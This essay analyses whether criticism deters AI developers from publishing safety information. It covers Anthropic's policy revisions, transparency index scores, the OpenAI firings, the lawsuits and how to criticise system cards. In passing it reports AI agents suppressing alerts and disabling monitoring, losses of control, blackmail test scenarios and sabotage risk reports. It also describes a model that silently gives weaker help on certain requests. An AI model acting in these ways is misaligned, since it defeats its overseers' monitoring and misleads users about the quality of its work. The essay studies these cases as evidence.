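The accusation that Anthropic had done this "quietly" was only partly fair. In its policy's changelog, Anthropic states that in March 2025 it decided not to keep the commitment, because dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. But the summary in Anthropic's online version history mentions only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards. Obsolete updated its article to say that a marked-up PDF on the same page discussed the change.

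In another change on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The list had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to trick a public model into answering than to steal a copy.

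Karnofsky later confirmed that employees had disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it required protection against skilled colleagues who already had access to the model, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. The amendment therefore resolved a real ambiguity, but Anthropic chose the easier reading just before the standard took effect. Outsiders could not tell from the text whether the company had corrected a mistake or weakened a requirement it was about to miss.

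### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it could neither rule out serious danger nor convince others that the danger existed. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety. Third, Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher levels' requirements on its own. The research organization RAND, for example, had concluded that no company could yet achieve security against the most capable state hackers without help from national security agencies.

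| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards fall short, unless a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones | Delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Stopping state-backed thieves | Anthropic would need this at higher levels of ability | Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry but does not promise it alone |
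| Plans for future safeguards | Largely undefined | A public roadmap of goals that are not binding |
| Assessing risk | Reports on particular thresholds and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside review | Experts give input on assessments | Public review of a risk report, under narrow conditions |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund observe that it reversed the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not match it. Now it begins with a lower level and raises it if rivals do the same or fall well behind.

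The new delay clause applies only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a risk report covers such a model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that a safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. It has voluntarily sought reviews from METR, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request one.

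Version 3.0 therefore required Anthropic to disclose more, even though it bound the company less. For example, Anthropic's risk reports have to discuss some models that it uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. A researcher who counted only Anthropic's promises would see a retreat and miss the progress on disclosure. Weakened commitments are therefore poor evidence that a company has become more secretive.

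Disclosure can also constrain a company, though more loosely. Anthropic committed to either keep following the safety practices it describes in a risk report or report the change. Karnofsky saw a similar effect after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. When someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. But this only stops Anthropic from doing things it would be embarrassed to explain.

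Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, almost three months before the roadmap's target date. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic chose a goal it thought it could reach and judged its own success, so this is better evidence that it works on its published goals than that the goals are demanding enough.

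### Karnofsky's argument for making revision easier

Karnofsky led the rewrite after pushing for it for about a year. He objected that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow", so that any change that loosened it looked dishonorable. He thinks this makes people afraid to admit mistakes or change what isn't working. The first version would have been "far less ambitious" if he had foreseen this reaction.

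One version of the deterrence claim is that companies will commit to less in the first place if critics punish every weakened commitment. Karnofsky asked people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a promise is bad in itself. He did not ask them to stop criticizing revisions.

Karnofsky also argued that the old thresholds distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. If the company concluded that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would need security that it could not build in time without pausing or something close to it. Its leaders thought that models might well reach those thresholds within two years, so employees felt enormous pressure to find that a model was not capable enough to cross them, or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he expected honesty to be easier in risk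 reports, where a finding of high risk leads to an explanation instead of a pause.

The pressure Karnofsky described was probably real, since he had little to gain from admitting it. But the same reasoning would count against any rule that attaches a serious consequence to a bad test result. A food factory that must close when it finds salmonella has a reason not to look very hard, and the usual remedy is to have someone else do the testing. Anthropic instead removed most of the consequences of a bad result and required outside review only in narrow circumstances.

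The old policy had also led to some disclosure. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. That conclusion was convenient for Anthropic, but it gave outsiders the reasoning they needed to disagree.

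This doesn't make version 3.0 a clear case of criticism causing a retreat. Karnofsky wrote that the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws, and began pushing for it in February 2025, three months before Obsolete's article. Karnofsky wished the change had come much sooner, and the prospect of criticism may even have delayed it, which would mean that critics helped keep the pause commitment in force longer.

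The remark about a less ambitious first version is better evidence of deterrence, but it is one person's guess about what they would have done differently. It is also unclear how much the public would have lost from a less ambitious policy. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. That work came from ASL-3, which turned out to be achievable. A more modest policy might have kept ASL-3 and left out the requirements that Anthropic later dropped.

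Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more welcoming to critics. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed version 3.0 among nine complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. He defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility, but also argued that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. A chief executive has good reasons to say this in public whether or not criticism affects what the company publishes.

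### Why critics wanted the change to cost something

The critics accepted more of Karnofsky's case than the debate's angry tone suggests. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. They disagreed with Karnofsky about whether Anthropic should face consequences for having made those promises.

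One reason was that people had relied on the promises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used them to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments might have accepted stricter ones. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the policy had played some role in recruitment and that many employees had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they should have. He counted himself among those who had shown poor judgment. But he did not accept that this had made regulation less likely, saying the voluntary rules were meant to prepare the way for laws.

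In the replies to Karnofsky, Habryka described a different kind of reliance. He said some people planning for competition with China had assumed that AI companies could protect their models from state hackers, because Anthropic had committed to doing so. Habryka had always considered this unachievable, so he thought the promise had misled them about what was possible. Another commenter had discussed the same kind of security with funders and policy researchers and had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy. The critics have good evidence of what employees said, but much less evidence of which decisions depended on it.

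Habryka compared the policy to a website's privacy policy. In his example, LessWrong assures a worried user that it has committed never to share private messages, then a week later uses its right to amend the policy and shares them. The user would not accept that the assurance had only described the policy at the time. The comparison explains why the right to amend did not settle the matter, but it overstates the immediate harm. The website shares the messages as soon as it amends its policy, whereas Anthropic changed its policy before it had declared that any model had crossed the upper thresholds.

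The other reason to penalize a company for dropping a commitment is that it makes promises informative. If companies can drop a commitment without being penalized, those that intend to keep it and those that don't will both make it, and readers learn nothing from it. Mowshowitz thought public anger was what had enforced the policy. Anthropic had now shown that it could abandon a commitment, so he wanted it to describe its new plans as intentions.

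A rough calculation shows how Karnofsky and Mowshowitz could both be right. Suppose an ambitious promise is worth 10 units to a company in trust, recruits and customers. A sincere company intends to keep the promise but has a 30 percent chance of finding it unworkable and dropping it, while an insincere company is certain to drop it. If the public reaction to dropping it does r units of harm to the company, the sincere company expects to lose 0.3r and the insincere one expects to lose r.

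- If r is below 10, both companies gain by making the promise, so it does not help readers tell them apart.
- If r is between 10 and about 33, only the sincere company gains, so the promise is informative.
- If r is above 33, neither company gains, and nobody makes the promise. This is the result that Karnofsky feared.

Critics can widen the useful range by going easier on revisions made for good reasons. If they halve the penalty for the sincere company, it will make the promise until r reaches about 67, and the insincere company will still stay silent above 10. But this only works if critics can tell a good reason from an excuse. They will sometimes get it wrong, which is an argument for penalizing every broken promise at least a little, as Mowshowitz wanted.

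Mowshowitz also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

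The delay is only six weeks, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so the delay probably does not meet Mowshowitz's test. It does show that a company can slow down without having promised to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Because Anthropic delayed by choice, it could end the delay without breaking any commitment, and outsiders would have less basis for objecting.

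### Questions to ask about a revision

The first thing to check is when the company announced the change. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the old rules, which gave outsiders time to respond. The security amendment of May 2025 deserved more suspicion because it came so close to the release of the model it applied to. Even version 3.0 could have come with more warning. Thomas said that staff could read similar drafts for at least three months, but Anthropic's policy only requires it to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

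It also matters whether the company explained what it had removed as well as what it had added. Anthropic did this for the pause commitment, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had also dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without giving a reason.

They found this by comparing the texts, which was harder than it should have been because Anthropic provides marked-up copies for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the largest change. Its policy requires it to record the differences in the changelog, but for version 3.0 it wrote only that the policy was a comprehensive rewrite and linked to the announcement. A critic who publishes a careful comparison therefore gives readers details that the company did not. Detailed comments can also improve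 the policy's text. Less than six weeks after releasing version 3.0, Anthropic clarified its definition of the research threshold because readers had found it ambiguous.

It also matters whether anyone relied on the old text. If Anthropic had dropped a minor testing deadline that nobody outside the company had noticed, a clear note in the changelog would have been enough. Someone who took a job there because of the pause commitment has a stronger complaint, even if dropping the commitment was right. Critics who say people relied on a promise should identify what the company told those people and what they did because of it.

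Finally, it helps to check whether rivals have any equivalent. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post had lost faith in Anthropic's promises, but was distressed that people were punishing it more for breaking them than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. That is one reader's impression, and OpenAI has its own safety policy. The complaint can be tested by comparing what each company's policy now requires and how easily the company can waive it. Most of the policies in METR's comparison include conditions for halting development. A fair comparison would count the lost pause commitment against Anthropic but credit it for its risk reports, since Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

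## How to tell deterrence by criticism from other reasons to withhold

When information disappears from a developer's documents, criticism is only one possible cause. AI developers as a group also scored lower for transparency in 2025 than in 2024, but that drop alone doesn't show that criticism made them more guarded.

### What a falling transparency score measures

The scores come from the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published in December 2025. The researchers score each company out of 100 by checking whether it discloses enough on each of 100 topics, called indicators. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, what the model can do, what risks it poses, and how people use it.

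| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered the rest | 40.69 | 95 |

Meta and Mistral, a French developer, lost far more points for transparency than the other companies. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

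The average fell partly because the sample changed. Five of the 14 companies from 2024 were absent in 2025, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added. These four averaged about 22. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The researchers had also rewritten the indicators, so a company could publish the same information as before and get a different score.

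The index's method of collecting information also matters. In 2024, companies wrote their own reports and often included facts they had never released. Six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic, did not prepare reports in 2025, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Not submitting a report is a way of disclosing less, but it doesn't show why a company chose to do so.

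Some of the decline in disclosure was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report.

Even a real decline in disclosure on this index may not involve safety. Of the 2025 indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, and many others concern how companies distribute it and what happens afterwards. A developer could therefore lose 20 points without cutting anything from its safety documents.

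The drops in score also don't correspond well to how much criticism each company received. Anthropic lost only 5 points in a period that included the headlines about Claude Opus 4. Google lost 6, although British lawmakers had joined the complaints about its late documents for Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's loss of 14 points fits the deterrence claim better. Nobody has counted how much criticism Meta and Mistral received over the same months, so the comparison is rough.

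The index also provides an example of disclosure increasing after criticism. In the first edition, the researchers publicly criticized ten well-known companies for disclosing only about a third of what they should. By the next edition, seven months later, every company assessed both times had published something new, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the researchers had also told each company exactly which information was missing and then worked with its staff for months, which few critics do.

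The researchers suggest that weak incentives explain the 2025 scores. The five companies in the sample that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a company may withhold information because publishing it would bring no reward, even if it doesn't fear anyone's reaction.

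### Competitors

To compare the other explanations, suppose a developer reports in its system card that testers got past its safeguards in 9 of 100 attempts. Newspapers ridicule the company, and it gives no figure in its next card.

A developer worried about rivals would withhold anything that could save those rivals time or money, including results that make the developer look good. Companies in the index disclose least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Information about at least the first two is valuable to a competitor. Energy use gives a rough idea of how large a training run was, which may help explain why ten of the 13 companies publish none of the key environmental information. Anthropic cited competition when it redacted much of what METR had learned about AI speeding up its research.

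Developers may also stay silent about training data to avoid copyright suits. Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion in 2025, and a developer that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. IBM, which scored 95, is the only company in the index that describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies that do so were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers.

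In the example, a rival learns little from the 9 percent failure rate but a lot from the description of how the safeguards work. A developer worried about competition would therefore publish the figure and cut the description. It would also withhold impressive results that a company worried about critics would gladly announce.

A company's willingness to show the material to METR in confidence does not distinguish fear of rivals from fear of public criticism, because a company with either fear would rather show it to METR than to the public.

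### Deadlines and approval rules

Preparing a document for release takes time, as the Anthropic employee in the forum exchange pointed out, and developers often release models in a hurry. But a shortage of staff cannot explain much at the largest companies. AI21 Labs scored 66, while Meta, a much larger company, scored 31. If a company of Meta's size has no time to write a technical report, it is because its managers have prioritized other work.

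A developer that rushes a release will usually publish safety information late rather than withhold it for good. Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 weeks after releasing the model, which fits a rushed release better than a decision to hide the contents. If haste were the cause in the example, the missing failure rate would appear a month later, and the first version of the card would also lack dull sections that no journalist had mentioned. Haste is a poor explanation if the developer publishes everything else on time and the failure rate never appears.

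Companies also have rules about who must approve a publication. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. The researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look worse than others.

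A rule like this slows publication from the date it takes effect, on every subject it covers, and embargoed papers come out about six months late. Criticism would instead cause a drop in publications soon after an attack, mostly on whatever the critics had attacked.

But a rule alone does not show why the company made it. According to the researchers, DeepMind's vetting protected both commercial secrets and Gemini's reputation. To know which concern stopped a particular paper, someone would have to see the reviewers' comments on it.

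### The OpenAI firings and who may talk to outside reviewers

Approval rules also govern what employees may tell outsiders in private. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI told the newspaper that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). It did not say what the information was or who received it.

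The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he had received no further details.

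Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

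The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, since an employee whose job is to talk to METR can still break a rule about what to send or how to send it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, and the public evidence supports little more than that. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule or used one against people who had been too forthcoming.

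Neither account describes critics deterring OpenAI from publishing. METR was an invited investigator, and the researchers worked for the company. They feared that colleagues might now hesitate to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, staff would be less open with reviewers, but the official documents might not get any shorter. OpenAI went on publishing reports of misbehaving agents that October, so counting its publications would not have revealed the problem.

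METR is better placed than the public to notice if OpenAI becomes less forthcoming. Slower answers from OpenAI's staff at the next review, or answers that all go through a lawyer, would support the researchers' fear. A company worried mainly about hostile coverage would have less reason to restrict private conversations with METR, unless it expected METR to publish what it learned. METR had already published a detailed report on the break-in at the end of August.

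### Lawsuits that quote the companies

A company's lawyers may want to remove a sentence that no critic has noticed. Two lawsuits from November 2026 show why.

Four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued only OpenAI in the same court over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents.

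Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), and he is asking for $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The claims in both suits are allegations, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the nonprofits' case a day after they filed it (2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

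Both sets of plaintiffs use the companies' own statements as evidence. The nonprofits do so most openly. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the companies' warnings of catastrophe and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Bonta's case, set out in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, relies more on the contrast between what OpenAI promised and what it did. An earlier suit by Florida's attorney general quotes an OpenAI statement about a flaw in one of its models, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

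| What the company said | Who quotes it | What they use it to argue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closely monitors its models and tests them in secure environments | California | OpenAI misled the public |
| AI-powered cyberattacks are a danger (OpenAI, over nearly a decade) | California | OpenAI understood the risk it was taking |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (October 2026) | California | OpenAI's assurances were deceptive |
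| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (told to the attorney general's office) | California | The known attacks may be a small part of the total |
| Insurers might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe (Anthropic, to investors) | Nonprofits | The danger is too great to allow |
| Human-level AI could "permanently destroy humanity" (Google DeepMind paper) | Nonprofits | The danger is too great to allow |
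| GPT-4o's answers had been skewed (OpenAI, April 2025) | Florida | ChatGPT is less reliable than OpenAI claimed |

The first row gives companies a reason to drop reassurances they cannot support, and the public would lose little if they did. The other rows are more worrying because the statements were candid. A developer that had never warned about cyberattacks would still have had to explain the break-in, but Bonta would have found it harder to argue that the company knew the risk.

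Withholding information also carries legal risks. Bonta complains of OpenAI's "lack of transparency" and accuses it of answering subpoenas with little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Anthropic's warning about insurance appeared in the document it filed to sell shares, where omitting a serious risk can itself lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers can also use its disclosures in its defence. Its spokesperson responded to California's suit by citing the technical report it had published, the independent report it had commissioned and its framework for reporting misbehaving models.

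Publicly promising to be careful can also create legal risk. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A lawyer worried about that suit would advise against joint statements but might see no problem with one company announcing a delay on its own.

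The lawyers in the example would object to disclosing the failure rate if it proved that the company knew its safeguards were weak. They would object just as much if no newspaper had mentioned it. They would also want staff to stop writing about weak safeguards in emails and internal presentations, which journalists never see but a court can demand. A company that feared only critics would have much less reason to be careful in private. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control became public through Bonta's complaint, so a company might now be more guarded with regulators too.

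So far there is little sign that legal pressure has stopped OpenAI from publishing. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) dates the formal investigation to August 2026 and the subpoena to late September. OpenAI introduced its reporting framework between those dates and published more incidents after the subpoena, but the suits are only weeks old. Because California sued OpenAI and not its rivals, a researcher could compare OpenAI's next few system cards with Google's and Anthropic's. If only OpenAI's cards became vaguer on the subjects in Bonta's complaint, that would suggest that lawyers were responsible, though criticism could also be the cause, since critics were attacking OpenAI over the same incidents.

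### Details that could help an attacker

Some information should stay private regardless of what critics or competitors would do with it. For example, a developer that tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen cannot safely publish the model's best answers.

These cases are fairly easy to recognize, because a company can usually publish the conclusion and leave out the dangerous part. The developer in the example would report the 9 failures and withhold the prompts that caused them. It would withhold the prompts even if its safeguards had held in 99 of 100 attempts. A company avoiding criticism would instead withhold the failure rate, because that is the embarrassing part.

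An independent reader with full access can check a company's claim that something is too dangerous to publish. METR did this for Anthropic's sabotage report in October 2025 and judged the redactions justified on balance. Without such a reader, the claim is a convenient excuse. It is most doubtful when the company is withholding just a number, or when its rivals have already published the same kind of result without harm.

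### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal records would be the most direct evidence. A draft of the system card that still includes the failure rate, along with a comment about deleting it, could show who wanted the figure removed and when it was deleted.

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such records, but the resulting evidence would be skewed. Courts usually cannot demand a company's conversations with its lawyers, so the files would tend to understate legal motives. Plaintiffs also choose which documents to quote, and they have no reason to quote routine ones about deadlines.

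Interviews with staff can fill some of the gaps. Questions about a particular decision are better than questions about motives in general. An interviewer can ask what the draft contained two weeks before release, who asked for the change and what reason they gave. People may blame critics too often, because "our critics are unfair" is a more comfortable answer than "we ran out of time" or "the result made us look bad". The OpenAI firings will probably make candid interviews harder to get, particularly with current employees.

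Outsiders without access to records or staff can compare how often a developer drops results that critics attacked with how often it drops results they left alone. Suppose a system card reports 20 test results and critics attack five of them. The next card omits three of those five (60 percent) and three of the other 15 (20 percent). If rivals that nobody criticized dropped about 20 percent of both groups, changes in testing across the industry do not explain the difference.

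One pair of cards is still too little evidence to show deterrence. If the developer had dropped six of the 20 results at random, there would be about a 13 percent chance that three or more came from the five that had been criticized. A researcher would need to see the same pattern across several cards or several companies.

The harder problem is that critics attack the worst results, which are also the ones that lawyers fear and engineers are most likely to fix. A fair comparison needs results that were similarly bad and carried similar legal risk, but only some of which made the news. News coverage is erratic enough that such results should exist, for instance among the many in the Claude Opus 4 system card.

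The transparency index could support a larger version of the same test. It scored eight developers on the same 100 indicators in both 2023 and 2024, which gives 800 cases where a developer could have started or stopped disclosing something. Someone would still have to check press coverage to identify which of those cases drew public criticism between the two scorings.

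## How to criticize a published safety document without rewarding silence

A comparison like that would take months, and reviewers of a new system card usually have days. In the meantime, they can use a rule from a 2026 LessWrong post about scrutinizing system cards: a company should not face more hostility for publishing a poor card than for publishing none.

The post's author wants outsiders to read system cards closely, look for invalid arguments and plain errors, and publicize what they find. The author expects the cards to get worse by default, partly because companies will test early versions of their models instead of the ones they release, and will rely more on information they keep private. The author's main worry is that companies will have stronger reasons to mislead, because as models become more dangerous, a frank card is more likely to alarm a government into slowing the company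 down.

Outsiders can criticize only the safety documents that companies publish. If they do nothing else, they increase the penalty for disclosure but not for silence, so the most open company suffers most and its rivals learn to publish less. The proposed remedy is to pair each criticism with a demand that less open rivals disclose the same fact.

### A paired criticism

Anthropic's 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains a suitable passage. Anthropic disclosed that it had made Claude less effective at requests related to building frontier language models, such as designing chips or training infrastructure for them. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll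 never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with highlighting the passage. The title contains the objection, which is that users would not find out. A paired criticism could read:

> Anthropic discloses in its system card that Claude gives weaker help to people building frontier language models. Anthropic's reason is that it does not want to speed up developers who ignore its terms. That might justify refusing these requests openly, but not giving worse answers without telling the user, who may be doing legitimate research and may waste weeks on bad advice. Anthropic should tell users whenever the restriction applies. Google and OpenAI should state whether their models restrict help in the same way and, if so, whether they tell users.

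The last sentence is a question to Google and OpenAI and doesn't accuse them of anything. A company that has never restricted its model in this way can easily answer in one sentence, but one that has must disclose it, lie and risk a leak, or visibly refuse to answer. The LessWrong post suggests adding that the silent rival's model is "possibly much more dangerous". A critic should add that only after searching the rival's documents, and only if the rival probably faced the same choice.

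### Working through a document

Before writing, a critic should check what the company tested and how. *Audit Cards* (2025) attributes poor transparency partly to the lack of reporting standards and proposes a standard record of a test's context, called an audit card. If a company provides no such record, a critic can look for the same information elsewhere: how much access the testers had, what resources they used, what they assumed, what limits they acknowledged, and whether they tested the released version. Many headlines about blackmail by Claude Opus 4 left out how testers had set up the scenario.

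It also helps to ask the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) labels some objections as resolved through private correspondence. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic needed to analyse why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, but withdrew the complaint after Anthropic explained the cause. METR also downgraded a concern that some of the model's training tasks rewarded seeking power, after Anthropic described further automated scans and a human check of the 4 percent of tasks that the original scan had missed.

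Asking the company questions can also turn up new problems. Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect other undetected mistakes in the report. A critic without METR's access can still email the company and the people who designed the test, set a deadline for replies, and publish any questions that go unanswered.

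The critic should then separate the finding from the company's decision to publish it. One way is to ask whether the criticism would still apply if an outsider had discovered the same fact. "Anthropic weakens answers without telling users" would still apply, but "Anthropic has published a frightening test result" would not, because the only action it attributes to Anthropic is publishing. Verbs such as "admits" and "confesses" cause a milder version of the same problem by making a voluntary report sound forced.

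Next, the critic should credit what the company disclosed. The LessWrong post recommends praising the good parts of even a bad card. Outside researchers who reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release) wrote in one sentence that the company's disclosure had made their analysis possible and that other developers should disclose as well. Credit works best when it is that specific. If a company reports that a safeguard failed, the critic should acknowledge the report in a sentence but still treat the failure as a failure.

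The critic can then state the flaw at full strength. METR's review uses a scale on which a minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue adds real doubt about a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would overturn it. This scale is useful because it measures how much an error matters, so a critic can call an error critical without guessing whether anyone intended it. Strong language is fair if the error is that serious. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist read a 120-page Anthropic system card and could offer no better defence of its conclusions than that Anthropic might have had other reasons it never wrote down. That is a damning criticism, and Anthropic could answer it only by publishing more.

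The critic should give a verdict on the document before comparing the company with less open developers, so that "others are worse" cannot soften it. The comparison should be of what each company disclosed, because test scores are often not comparable. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that developers test different things and may run the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. Some important claims are not benchmark results, such as OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model". But anyone can check whether a model card reports a particular kind of test. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents AI models as trading cards, lets readers compare the models' safety evidence and find gaps in developers' reporting.

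Finally, the critic should say what correction would answer the criticism. Criticism rewards silence if deleting the passage would satisfy the critic as much as fixing the problem. "Report how many of the 100 runs failed" is therefore better than "stop alarming people," which a company could satisfy by deleting the passage. The LessWrong post also suggests keeping a ranked list of improvements and sharing it with anyone at the companies, so that the staff who write the next card know what to fix first.

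Sometimes a company cannot fix its argument because nobody knows how. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can verify. In such cases, a critic can ask for the underlying evidence instead of a better conclusion. If a developer claims that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, a critic could ask it to publish examples of what the monitoring caught and missed.

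### How a scoring system can reward silence

Many critics turn their reviews into scores or rankings, and a badly designed score can reward silence even when the review itself is careful. Suppose a good system card should contain ten items. Developer A publishes six sound items and four flawed ones. Developer B publishes two sound items and leaves out the other eight. The table shows how A and B score under four rules, and how A would score if it deleted its flawed items.

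| Scoring rule | A | B | A after deleting its flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the flaws (fewer is better) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound 1, flawed 0.5, missing 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Sound 1, flawed −1, missing 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Sound 1, flawed −1, missing −2 | 2 | −14 | −2 |

Counting flaws makes B look better, although B has told the public far less. A journalist who lists everything wrong with each company's card is doing roughly this. Under the third rule the two companies tie, and A can triple its score by deleting four items. The fourth rule penalizes flaws just as severely but gives A no reason to delete anything. A rule discourages deletion when a flawed item scores higher than a missing one, however harsh both scores are.

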